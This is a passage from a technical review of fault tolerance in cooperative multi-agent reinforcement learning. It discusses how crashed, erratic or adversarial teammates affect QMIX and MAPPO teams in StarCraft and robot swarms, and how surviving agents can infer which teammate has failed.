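Here $e_t$ is the team's performance at the current crash rate, $\beta$ is a threshold and $\rho$ sets the size of the adjustment. The indicator $I$ is 1 if the team reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.003$, reaching the threshold raises the crash rate to 0.1027 and missing it lowers the rate to 0.0997. The rate therefore tends to stay near the highest rate at which the team still performs about as well as $\beta$ requires.

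The coach uses a re-sampling rule alongside the adaptive schedule, because independent draws sometimes crash so many agents at once that the rest can learn little from the episode. It discards any draw with more than $n \times \alpha$ crashed agents, where $n$ is the team size. Taken literally, this rule would prevent any crashes in a team of eight until $\alpha$ reaches 0.125, because $n \times \alpha$ is below 1 until then.

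The adaptive schedule with re-sampling had the highest average win rate on every map at every crash rate. At a crash rate of 0.10, its advantage over ordinary QMIX ranged from 2.7 points on `8s_vs_3s5z` to 22.3 on `3s_vs_5z`. The simpler schedules gave mixed results. On `8m_vs_5z`, training at a fixed crash rate of 0.10 raised the win rate at that crash rate from 71.6% to 78.0%, but lowered it from 94.1% to 90.0% when crashes were rare. The rising schedule made almost no difference on that map.

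It is less clear that adapting the crash rate helped. Without the re-sampling rule, the adaptive schedule did worse than the fixed rate of 0.10 on three of the four maps when Zhao and colleagues tested at the highest crash rate. The fixed schedules had no cap on the number of crashes, so the comparison mixes the effect of adapting the rate with the effect of the cap.

The results also depend on tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $\rho$ from 16 combinations, and their main result for `3s_vs_5z` uses the best of the seven they list. The other six gave between 65.0% and 75.5% at the highest crash rate, and only one exceeded the fixed schedule's 74.8%.

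Some of the gain also has little to do with crashes. On `3s_vs_5z` at a crash rate of 0.01, adaptive training raised the win rate by 21.6 points, although only 3% of episodes at that rate contain a crash. Better handling of crashes can account for at most 3 of those points, so the rest must come from better play in episodes without a crash. Ordinary QMIX had a standard deviation of 15.5 points between training runs in this setting, so some of its runs may have learned the map badly.

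### Lost strength and lost coordination

A crash removes a fighter and may also make the remaining fighters play worse. The published win rates mix episodes with and without crashes, which hides the size of both effects. A rough calculation, which Zhao and colleagues do not report, can separate the two groups of episodes.

Let $w_0$ be the win rate when nobody crashes and $w_1$ the win rate when at least one unit does. The chance that all eight agents are healthy is $0.99^8 = 92.3\%$, $0.95^8 = 66.3\%$ or $0.90^8 = 43.0\%$, depending on the crash rate. For ordinary QMIX on the evenly matched map, the first and last figures give

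$$0.923\,w_0 + 0.077\,w_1 = 85.3$$
$$0.430\,w_0 + 0.570\,w_1 = 43.6$$

The solution is about 92% without a crash and 7% with one. These two numbers predict 63% at the middle crash rate, where the measured figure is 64.8%. On `8m_vs_5z` the same calculation gives 98% and 52%, and predicts 82% in the middle against a measured 82.3%. The estimates for all four maps, using an exponent of 3 for the three-Stalker team, are:

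| Map | Ordinary, no crash | Ordinary, crash | Adaptive, no crash | Adaptive, crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `3s5z_vs_3s5z` | 92% | 7% | 94% | 20% |
| `8m_vs_5z` | 98% | 52% | 96% | 70% |
| `8s_vs_3s5z` | 92% | 51% | 97% | 52% |
| `3s_vs_5z` | 68% | 26% | 90% | 51% |

On the evenly matched map, a crash apparently turns a likely win into a likely defeat. Lost strength could explain most of that change, since seven working units face eight equally strong enemies. That explanation is less convincing on `8m_vs_5z`, where seven working Marines still outnumber five Zealots.

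Comparing teams from ordinary and adaptive training gives a minimum for the loss caused by poor coordination. Both teams have the same units and suffer the same faults, so any difference between them in the crash episodes must come from how the healthy units play. Poor coordination accounts for at least 18 of the 46 points that ordinary QMIX loses to a crash on `8m_vs_5z`, and at least 13 of the 85 it loses on the evenly matched map. The rest could come from lost strength, or from lost coordination that adaptive training failed to restore.

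The estimate assumes that crashes are independent in the test and that the win rate is the same however many units crash. The second assumption is doubtful. At a crash rate of 0.10, about a third of the episodes with a crash have two or more. If two crashes always meant defeat, ordinary QMIX would win about 11% of single-crash episodes on the evenly matched map and about 80% on `8m_vs_5z`. This alternative fits the middle figure for `8m_vs_5z` less well, predicting 86%, but it can't be ruled out. The 52% is therefore best read as an average over episodes with one crash and episodes with several.

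Results also vary a lot between training runs. The rise from 7% to 20% on the evenly matched map has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be chance. The rise from 52% to 70% on `8m_vs_5z` has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is much less likely to be chance. On `8s_vs_3s5z`, adaptive training seems to have improved only the healthy teams, though the runs differ too much to be sure. Reporting the fault-conditioned win rate, as Mguni and colleagues do, would settle such questions directly.

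### How one erratic unit disrupts a healthy one

Zhao and colleagues give an example of lost coordination in a battle between Marines and Zealots. Marines shoot from a distance but have half the Zealots' health, and both move at the same speed. The Marines do best by taking turns firing and drawing the enemy. One Marine starts acting at random, and a working Marine near it stops acting sensibly too. Marines with adaptive training avoid this.

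A likely cause is that a policy treats its teammates' behaviour as informative. During ordinary training, a Marine usually steps forward for a reason, and its neighbour learns to respond. An erratic Marine steps forward at random and triggers the same response, or it ends up where a competent teammate never stands, and the neighbour has learned no useful response to that. The neighbour's odd move then becomes part of what other Marines observe.

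Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They attacked one agent at a time and monitored how sharply each agent's policy reacted to small changes in its observation. In one episode with five agents moving to landmarks, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 crossed the alarm threshold first, at step 7, while agent 3's own signal stayed fairly low. With MADDPG, the first alarm pointed to the wrong agent in about 12% of five-agent navigation episodes and 16% of StarCraft episodes.

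Timing also affects the damage. Shefin and colleagues made the same attack at moments when the critic's estimates showed that an agent's action strongly influenced a teammate, and at other moments. In three-agent navigation with MADDPG, attacks at the influential moments caused longer instability in 78% of the paired comparisons. In StarCraft the figure was 55%, barely above chance. These attacks used the worst available action, so random faults would probably spread less.

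A team that has learned only one strategy can also do badly when a teammate acts erratically. On `8s_vs_3s5z`, ordinary QMIX learned only to attack continuously, which is enough when all eight Stalkers work. A weakened team would do better to split up, with some Stalkers repeatedly shooting at the Zealots and stepping back while the others concentrate on the enemy Stalkers. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents have little incentive to look for such a plan during training once a simple one wins.

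Even when training includes crashes, QMIX's learning target is calculated as if a crashed agent were about to recover and act competently, unless the program marks the agent's other actions as unavailable. This is true however long the agent has been acting at random. Training with crashes does reliably give the healthy agents practice with the strange positions and observations that faulty teammates cause, and they learn useful responses.

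### When a broken teammate is worse than a missing one

A live but immobile teammate can do more harm than a dead one. The clearest evidence comes from real robots with hand-written rules. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield ran a swarm of ten small wheeled robots that moved together toward an infrared beacon. When a robot had not had to avoid another for 2.5 seconds, it turned toward the centre of the swarm, which it estimated from the infrared signals its neighbours flashed.

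A robot that loses all power stops flashing and becomes an ordinary obstacle. One that loses only its motors keeps flashing, so the others keep turning back toward it. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, with ten runs per condition:

| Failure | Mean time to get away |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no slowing effect | 328 s |
| One robot without power | 387 s |
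| Two robots without power | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1279 s |

One dead robot added about a minute to the swarm's time to reach the beacon, which is within the variation between runs. One immobile but flashing robot added more than nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

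Adding robots does not solve this problem. In this swarm, speed falls with the square root of the number of robots $N$, while the swarm's diameter grows with it. To leave a failed robot behind, the swarm has to move half its diameter on average, which takes

$$t = \frac{D\sqrt{N}/2}{C/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{D}{2C}\,N$$

where $D$ and $C$ are constants for spacing and speed. The ten-robot result implies about 88 seconds per robot, so a swarm of 40 would need almost an hour. If each robot fails every eight hours on average, a swarm of 40 suffers a new failure every 12 minutes. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that its chance of continuing to work is only about one half. This extrapolates from ten robots and assumes that every failure is of the worst kind.

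Shutting down a faulty robot ends its misleading signal but leaves its body in the way. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) simulated robots that fetch resources through three corridors, each two metres wide. Robots that had shut down sometimes clustered and completely blocked the way for working ones. O'Keeffe's alternative is to detect wear early enough for a robot to drive back to base. In almost all cases tested, this worked about as well as shutting robots down on the spot, or better.

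StarCraft units can also get in one another's way. *CuDA2* (2024) adds units that cannot attack their own side but can break up its formation by colliding with teammates. However, these units learn to do harm, so a unit moving at random would disrupt the formation less.

An erratic StarCraft unit may be better than none, because some of its random actions will be shots at the enemy and it can draw fire that would otherwise hit a healthy unit. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same policies with the faulty unit removed, for example with seven Marines instead of eight, so it is uncertain whether a team wins less often with a random teammate than with a missing one.

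In tasks that need several agents at once, the harm from a frozen or erratic teammate depends on how the others respond. If two agents keep waiting beside a heavy object for a third that has frozen, the team loses the work of all three. If the third had disappeared instead, the other two might have moved on to a lighter object.

### One and two malfunctions in a six-agent swarm

In *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2024) tested erratic teammates in a task of this kind. In their Lumberjacks environment, six agents must cut down all the trees on a grid within 100 steps. Each tree has a level, which is the number of agents that must work on it at the same time. The team gains 30 points per tree and loses 0.06 per step, so slow work can lower the score by at most 6 points, and any larger drop means that trees are still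 standing.

In one study, a team of six agents trained with QMIX for 2 million steps, then played 100 test episodes. One agent began acting at random after the 50th episode, and the team's reward dropped substantially. Another team had trained with one random agent between steps 800,000 and 1 million. It scored just as well as the first team when all six agents worked, and better when one acted at random.

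Training with two random agents did not help in the same way. When two agents failed in the test, both the ordinary team and the team trained this way lost much of their reward, and the latter seemed to lose more. Pina and colleagues suggest that two failures during training make it harder for the agents to learn to work together.

The two practice schedules differ in more than the number of faulty agents. In one, a single agent malfunctioned for 200,000 steps, and the team then had a million normal steps to recover. In the other, two agents malfunctioned for 700,000 steps, and the team had only 500,000 to recover. The poor result may therefore come from the long disruption or the short recovery. Four healthy agents out of six may also have been too few for some trees, whatever the team learned, unless the random agents happened to help.

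Pina and colleagues also trained agents that each learn their own Q-values, without QMIX's mixing network. The rewards of these independent learners did not fall noticeably when teammates malfunctioned during training, but they were far below QMIX's throughout. Pina and colleagues suspect that faulty agents disrupt QMIX through the mixing network. This may be partly right, but independent learners receive the same team reward, so a teammate's mistakes affect them too. A simpler explanation is that the independent learners cooperated little to begin with, so malfunctions had little cooperation to disrupt. The result also comes from rewards during training, which are weaker evidence than a test of finished policies.

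### Faults that begin mid-episode or come and go

When an agent crashes at the start of an episode, the others have time to adjust. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) instead studies agents that stop partway through and can no longer move, communicate or observe. In the basic test, three MADDPG agents have 35 steps to catch one prey. They caught it in 87.2% of episodes when all three worked and in 38.2% when one froze at step 5. In the paper's example, the two working agents approached the prey, then wandered in place near it until it escaped.

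The proposed remedy, AACFT, trains on faults that strike at random times and adds attention to the policies and critics. The working agents' observations include a marker for a failed teammate, so they don't have to infer the failure. AACFT teams succeeded in 78.9% of episodes when a fault struck at step 5 and 84.6% when it struck at step 25, compared with 84.1% without any fault. A late fault has little effect if the chase is nearly over. The figures for MADDPG and AACFT come from separate experiments, but they suggest that two healthy pursuers are often enough to succeed and that much of MADDPG's loss was avoidable.

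F-MADDPG's mask gives a removed drone no weight, which would be a mistake for some frozen teammates. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, a failed agent carries valuable resources, and a particular survivor has to return and touch it before the chase can continue. The survivors' attention moved to the failed agent until one of them reached it, and then back to the prey.

Random fault times also unbalance the training data. Most episodes begin similarly, but what happens after a fault depends on which agent failed and when. Shi and colleagues therefore replay steps more often if a network still makes large errors on them. Late in training, this increased the share of replayed steps that came after a fault by nearly 30%. In their hardest scenario, two patrolling agents have to chase an enemy that has disabled the third, and AACFT learned no effective strategy for this without the change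 in replay.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests teams against brief faults. At each step, each agent's action has a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with a random valid one. Every member is then slightly unreliable, but none is out of action for long. Even at 40%, an agent has only about a 1% chance of having its next five actions all replaced. The test measures tolerance of noisy control, and a team could do well in it yet fail to cope with one member that acts at random for a whole battle.

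Mguni and colleagues also use faults that come and go, and their training method learns when to inject them. They found robustness hardest to achieve in small teams, where each failed agent is a larger share of the team and fewer others can take over its work.

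## Teammates that act against the team

Some of an erratic teammate's random actions help the team, some hurt it and many make little difference, but an adversarial teammate can stick to a harmful plan. For example, if a StarCraft unit picks at random from five actions, moving in one of four directions or standing still, it has about a one in ten million chance of taking ten steps in a row away from the battle. An adversarial unit will retreat like this whenever that hurts the team most.

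### Why a worst case exists

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the other agents have finished learning. Their policies are fixed, so from the compromised agent's point of view they are part of the environment, like the terrain. Finding the most harmful behaviour is then an ordinary single-agent learning problem with the team's reward reversed:

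$$\max_{\pi_i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\big)\right]$$

Here agent $i$ takes its actions from the policy $\pi_i$ that is being learned, and every other agent keeps its old policy.

If there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, agent $i$ has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them gives the team its lowest expected return. Choosing randomly among policies can't lower the return further, because an average is never below its smallest term. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to an attacker who also chooses which agents to control. There are finitely many possible groups too, so one of them is the most harmful.

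In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) prove a similar result for a stronger adversary, which sees the whole team's planned actions before replacing its own. If the team's policy depends only on the current state and time step, this adversary can do the most damage without memory or randomness. It may need memory if the agents remember earlier observations, as QMIX agents usually do. If the adversary has to act without seeing the team's planned actions, the team may do better by randomizing them.

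Freezing and acting at random are also policies that agent $i$ could follow, so neither can do more harm than the worst policy. But a learning algorithm may miss the worst policy, so the true worst case may be worse than a test with a learned adversary shows.

### One hostile Stalker

Lin and colleagues tested a QMIX team on the SMAC map `2s3z`, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. Their main attack altered one Stalker's observations so that it chose harmful actions, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. In a separate test they controlled the Stalker's actions directly, which is closer to an adversarial teammate. They played 500 games with each behaviour:

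| Behaviour of one Stalker | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest-valued action according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest-valued action according to its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned worst policy | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions alone lowered the win rate from 99.8% to 3.4%. The learned adversarial policy could lower it by only another 3.4 points, so the win rate is a poor measure of how much worse an adversary is than a random teammate. The average reward is a better measure because it also counts damage to the enemy in lost games. Random actions reduced the average reward by about 84% as much as the learned policy did.

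The two naive methods choose whichever action has the lowest Q-value at each step. This works poorly for sustained sabotage, because a Q-value estimates the return if the agent plays well afterwards. Under both methods, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden until its team had lost, so it behaved much like a removed teammate.

Under the learned policy, the Stalker again left its team at once and hid until the others were nearly defeated. It then approached the enemy, usually backed away once it came within sight, and was killed. Lin and colleagues also saw it sometimes lure some of its teammates. A hiding Stalker contributes almost nothing, so the further drop in reward from about 10.5 to 9.4 probably came from the other four units doing less damage. If so, misleading its teammates caused roughly a tenth of the total loss.

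A more recent study supports the view that most of the harm on this map comes from lost fighting strength. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) disabled one randomly chosen unit on `2s3z`, and their ordinary QMIX team won no games. Four units were left against five equally strong enemies, a bad position that a team always trained with five units handles badly. A team can therefore lose every game on `2s3z` without a hostile teammate.

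### The traitor among the marines

A better test of sabotage needs a team that could win without the traitor. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer with a battle between two groups of eleven Marines. They adapted it from the standard map `10m_vs_11m`, in which ten learned Marines beat eleven scripted ones almost every time, so ten should in principle still be able to win if the eleventh did nothing useful.

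One Marine was trained as a "traitor" while the other ten kept their existing policies. The traitor was rewarded when its own side took damage, lost units or lost the battle, and penalized when the enemy suffered. It had no access to the full state or its teammates' observations.

Without a traitor, QMIX and MAPPO teams both won all 32 test games. With one, QMIX teams won 6.25% of games and MAPPO teams won none. The traitor hid behind its teammates while they attacked as usual, and went forward to be killed only after they were all dead. Since ten Marines can normally win without help, Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that the traitor's actions affected its teammates' decisions.

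This is stronger evidence of sabotage than the Stalker test, but the ten Marines that usually win had trained as a team of ten, whereas the ten loyal Marines here had trained as part of a team of eleven. The study did not test the eleven-Marine policies with one Marine removed. On a similar map with eight Marines on each side, Lee and colleagues' QMIX team won 92.8% of games at full strength and 13.3% with one Marine missing. Some of the harm attributed to the traitor may therefore arise because the team never learned to fight without one of its members.

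The paper also suggests that QMIX is more robust to traitors than MAPPO. Each method played 32 games, so 6.25% is two wins, which is too few to tell which method is more robust. The MAPPO team even killed more enemy Marines on average, 6.3 against 4.8 for the QMIX team.

### Adversarial minority influence

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, tried to make the adversary better at misleading its teammates. In their method, AMI, the adversary earns its usual reward for the team's failure plus a bonus for influence:

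$$r = r^{\text{adv}} + \lambda I$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The difficulty is measuring $I$. A common measure of influence between agents is mutual information, which is how much one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For the adversary's action now and teammate $j$'s action at the next step, it is

$$H(a^j_{t+1}) - H(a^j_{t+1} \mid a^{\text{adv}}_t)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, given the state and the teammates' current actions. An adversary can raise this number without influencing anyone. It only has to choose actions that match what its teammates were about to do, which makes the second term small. In the tests, a bonus based on mutual information often made the attack weaker than no bonus at all.

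AMI drops the second term and trains the adversary to steer its teammates toward specific actions. During training, a second learning agent picks a target action for each teammate, looking for the combination that would hurt the team most. A separate network predicts how each teammate will respond to the adversary, and the bonus is larger when the predicted responses are closer to the targets. The adversary can't inspect its teammates' networks or alter their observations, and after training it acts on its own observations alone.

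Of the attacks compared, AMI was the strongest in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 tasks were in StarCraft, and in the other six several agents jointly controlled a robot's body. In the battle of ten Marines against eleven, the adversary caused some teammates to take a longer route, so the first group met the whole enemy force alone and the second met the survivors. The Marines also spread their shots over many enemies instead of concentrating on one at a time. A missing or hidden unit would not obviously cause these losses of coordination. The scores are the adversary's own rewards, so they rank the attacks but don't show what share of battles the team still won.

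Li, Guo and colleagues also ran the attack on real robots. Ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. The researchers trained all the policies in simulation, froze them, and ran ten real trials with each attack method. The adversary's score was the distance between the robots. Under the other attacks, the adversary drove off and the remaining nine robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one robot left the majority and joined the adversary, but the practical harm was modest because the other eight still gathered correctly. AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than that of the next best attack, a statistically significant difference.

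### Newer algorithms under attack

Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent win rates. Their attack splits the team into two groups, hides each group from the other, and replaces actions in the smaller group with those least related to what the larger group is doing. In practice, the affected units retreat. The attack is not a pure test of an adversarial teammate, because it alters observations as well as actions and breaks up cooperation without directly minimizing the team's reward.

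The same study introduces IBAL, a version of QMIX trained under this kind of interference. On the three smallest maps the attack controls at most one unit, which allows a rough comparison with removing one. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Map | Method | No attack | One unit removed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `3m` | QMIX | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | IBAL | 98.6 | 25.0 | 78.3 |
| `3s_vs_3z` | QMIX | 99.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
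| | IBAL | 99.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| `2s3z` | QMIX | 97.6 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| | IBAL | 99.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 |

For ordinary QMIX, the attack and the loss of a unit are about equally disastrous. IBAL avoids much of this damage with units that are no stronger. On `3m`, where three Marines fight three, IBAL does much better with an attacked Marine than with a missing one, perhaps because a retreating Marine can still draw enemy fire.

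MAPPO was no safer than QMIX. Its win rate on `2s3z` fell from 97.9% to 11.3% under the attack, and adding the same training kept it at 95.3%. The less predictable SMACv2 battles remain harder. With five units a side, QMIX's win rate fell from 45–61% without an attack to 5–11% under it, while IBAL's still fell from 52–78% to 33–50%.

An attacker may be able to harm a team without controlling any of its members. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral bystanders that take no part in the task and influence the team only through the shared surroundings. The bystanders were rewarded when the team took damage or its task was delayed. They reduced the team's win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps. The team kept all its members in these tests, so the loss of one can't explain the drop, but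 bystanders physically getting in the way may explain some of it.

### How far the worst case matters for drones

To use an adversarial teammate, an enemy has to take over a drone and keep it flying, which is harder than shooting it down. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that AMI requires direct control of a malicious agent. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers could hijack an agent or join an open system as an ordinary participant, but in their robot trials they installed the adversary themselves. The enemy would also need a way to practise against the team. A captured drone might make this possible, because all the drones in a team often run the same network, so copying it from one drone would show how the others behave. The bystander attack doesn't require a hijacking, but it also relies on practice against the team's policies.

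Most faults are unintentional. A robot with a broken motor does not choose its actions to confuse its neighbours as much as possible, so a team might never face anything close to its worst case. Faults can still mislead without intent, as the robots with dead motors in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm showed, and a systematic fault of this kind can do much more harm than its simple cause suggests.

The usual defence of worst-case tests is that nobody can list every fault in advance. Li, Mao and colleagues argue that in a swarm of a thousand robots a few will probably deviate from their policies, whether through hardware errors, software errors, hazards or enemy control. If $J(f)$ is the team's expected return when an agent has fault $f$, and $W$ is the return in the worst case for that agent, then

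$$J(f) \ge W$$

for every fault that works only through that agent's actions. An engineer who knows that $W$ is acceptable doesn't need to know which fault will occur. Two faulty drones or a radio blackout would fall outside the guarantee.

Ordinary flying experience can't replace such a test. Sun and Wang define the response gap as the difference between the actual return and the worst-case return, summed over episodes. They construct two situations that produce identical observable data, even though a policy that is safe in one can be unsafe in the other. A team may therefore fly for years with mild faults and learn nothing about how it would cope with severe ones.

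The defence is weaker for the tests researchers actually run, because these use a learned or hand-designed attack instead of the true worst case. WALL, one of the robust methods in Lee and colleagues' comparison, won 92.7% of games on `2s3z` against the attack it had trained on but 13.5% against the interaction-breaking attack, so the first figure was not a lower limit on its performance. These tests can prove that a team has a weakness, but a team that passes may still have weaknesses that the attacker did not find.

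Even an exact bound can be too loose to guide a design. On `2s3z` the bound is fairly tight for a random fault, since random actions leave a 3.4% win rate and the learned adversary leaves none. But the `2s3z` team has no spare strength. A larger or stronger team can often cope with a teammate that acts randomly, as the eight Marines did against five Zealots, but might still lose if that teammate deliberately worked against it. Guo, Chen and colleagues report no random-action baseline for the eleven-Marine battle, so the difference between random and adversarial actions there is unknown.

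A loose bound matters most when guarding against an adversarial teammate makes the healthy team worse. In an invented example, an ordinary policy wins 95% of missions with a healthy team, 50% with an erratic teammate and none with an adversarial one, while a cautious policy wins 85%, 60% and 40%. If 10% of missions have an erratic teammate and none have an adversarial one, the ordinary policy wins 90.5% overall and the cautious one 82.5%. With the erratic share still at 10%, the cautious policy wins more overall only if more than 16% of missions have an adversarial teammate. IBAL is encouraging because it did at least as well as QMIX on all six SMAC maps when there was no attack.

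Testing against attackers also takes effort that could go into finding other failures. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing tests have concentrated on adversaries and neglected cases in which healthy agents fail to cooperate. Their method compares the agents' Q-values at the start of an episode. All the agents share one reward, so if one agent's Q-values predict a return of 100 and another's predict 20, at least one prediction is wrong. In most of their experiments, choosing test episodes in which the Q-values differed widely exposed more failures than ordinary random or genetic search. The method finds weaknesses in a healthy team but doesn't measure how a broken teammate would affect it.

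There is also a middle course between random faults and total enemy control. In Li, Mao and colleagues' model, an affected agent follows the adversarial policy with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy otherwise:

$$\hat{\pi} = \epsilon\, \pi_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \epsilon)\, \pi_{\text{normal}}$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 gives the attacker full control. Setting it to 0.1 would test a drone that carries out a wrong command about a tenth of the time, with the wrong commands chosen to do the most harm. This gives a much tighter bound for an intermittent glitch. A dead motor affects every action, so $\epsilon$ would have to stay at 1, and the tester would have to narrow the range of possible actions instead.

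## Whether the survivors know who has failed

A retreating teammate may be hostile, broken or sensibly dodging fire, and each case calls for a different response. A team can handle this uncertainty in three ways. An outside source can report which teammates still work, the survivors can infer this from their teammates' behaviour, or the designers can choose policies that depend little on knowing it.

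### Status reports and their limits

F-MADDPG relies on the simulator to report each loss to the survivors immediately and without error. Real drones would usually track their teammates through radio messages that each drone sends at regular intervals. A missing message may mean that the drone has crashed, or only that the link failed briefly.

Suppose each drone sends one message per second and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. If the survivors treat a drone as failed after three missed messages in a row, they will make this mistake about a given healthy drone roughly once every 18 minutes. Waiting for five missed messages increases the interval to about 31 hours, but the team then keeps relying on a dead drone for five seconds. Real interference tends to come in bursts, so false alarms would probably be more common than this.

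Sun and Wang study Byzantine failures, in which a faulty member keeps acting and appears functional. A drone that has been hijacked or has a damaged motor can still send perfect status messages. A message that arrives on time shows only that the radio works, so the survivors have to look at what the teammate does to catch these failures.

### Hidden types and beliefs

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) model this kind of inference formally in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. In a Bayesian game, players don't know one another's types and revise their guesses as they play. At the start of each episode, every agent $i$ randomly receives a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for a faulty one. A cooperative agent carries out the action it chose, but the model replaces a faulty agent's action with one from an adversarial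 policy $\hat\pi$. Types stay the same throughout the episode, and at most one agent is faulty.

Unlike a crashed agent in the Crashed Dec-POMDP, the faulty agent here does as much harm as it can.

Each agent holds a belief, which is the probability of every possible combination of types given its own history:

$$b^i_t = p(\theta \mid H^i_t)$$

For a single teammate, the update is easiest to follow in odds. Each observed action $a_t$ multiplies the odds of a fault by how much more likely that action is from a faulty agent than from a healthy one:

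$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid H)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid H)} = \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{healthy})} \times \prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid \text{faulty})}{P(a_t \mid \text{healthy})}$$

Suppose a Marine is watching a teammate that has a 12.5% chance of being faulty, or odds of 1 to 7. Suppose also that with an enemy in range, a healthy Marine shoots 90% of the time and a faulty one 30%. If the teammate fails to shoot, the odds of a fault rise by a factor of $0.7/0.1 = 7$, which brings the probability to 50%. A second failure raises it to 87.5%. If the teammate then shoots, the odds fall by a factor of three and the probability drops to 70%.

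With these numbers, it takes about five observations on average to become 95% sure that a faulty teammate is faulty. If the faulty Marine still shot 70% of the time, it would take about 32 observations, and a small battle may be over by then.

### Hedging over the prior or acting on the belief

A team can use its uncertainty in two ways. A policy with *ex ante* robustness hedges: it maximizes the average return over the prior, the probabilities of the types before the episode begins. A policy with *ex interim* robustness, meaning partway through, maximizes the average over the current belief:

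$$\text{ex ante:} \quad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{ex interim:} \quad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big]$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$, and we take the minimum because the faulty agent is assumed to lower that return as much as it can. Li and colleagues argue that most earlier robust methods in effect aimed for the ex ante solution. Some went further and treated every teammate as an adversary, which makes a team too cautious, since an enemy is unlikely to control all of them.

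Suppose the Marine has to choose once between advancing and holding back. Advancing is worth 100 if the teammate is healthy and 0 if it is faulty, while holding back is worth 60 either way. At a 12.5% chance of a fault, advancing is worth 87.5 on average, so a policy that relies only on this prior probability always advances and gets nothing when the teammate is faulty. A policy that acts on an updated belief about the teammate holds back once the chance of a fault passes 40%. This policy averages 89.3 with one step of observation before the choice, 90.8 with two, and would average 95 with perfect information about the teammate's type.

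Li and colleagues prove that as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case adversary. The proof requires a finite number of types, each with a prior probability above zero. With enough evidence, the agents' belief converges to the true type. They then play the best policy for that type, so the ex ante policy cannot do better.

This guarantee is of little use in a short engagement, because the theorem sets no limit on how long the belief takes to settle. In the Marine example, two observations yield less than half of the possible gain. The StarCraft agents in the same study also discount later rewards by 5% per step, so a reward 60 steps away counts for less than a twentieth of an immediate one. Most of what these agents try to maximize therefore comes from the early steps, which the theorem doesn't cover.

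The belief also settles only if faulty behaviour eventually looks different from healthy behaviour. An adversary that fights normally until the decisive moment can't be identified before then, and identifying it afterwards doesn't restore the units lost because of it. The theorem suits a long patrol with many chances to recover much better than it suits a battle.

### How EIR-MAPPO learns its beliefs

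An exact Bayes update needs the probability of each action under the other agents' policies, which agents don't have access to once deployed. EIR-MAPPO, the method that Li and colleagues build on MAPPO, therefore approximates the belief with a recurrent network. The network takes an agent's observations in sequence and outputs the probability that each agent is faulty. It can be trained on labelled examples because the true types are known in simulation. The policy then takes the belief as an extra input. The theorem assumes exact updates, so it does not cover errors in the network's estimates.

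One randomly chosen agent is faulty in half of the training episodes, and none is in the other half. The adversary learns alongside the team but updates more often, so the team practises against an opponent that has had time to adapt to it. In StarCraft, the adversary updates five times for each update of the team's policy.

Training with a 50% chance of a fault gives the network plenty of examples, but it could make the agents too suspicious on real missions. If the network has learned its training odds well, a 90% belief in a fault means that the evidence favours a fault by 9 to 1. If only 1% of real missions have a faulty member, the same evidence justifies a belief of only about 8%. An engineer who knew the real rate could rescale the odds. Without this correction, the team would often stop cooperating with a healthy teammate.

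### Results in the matrix game, foraging and StarCraft

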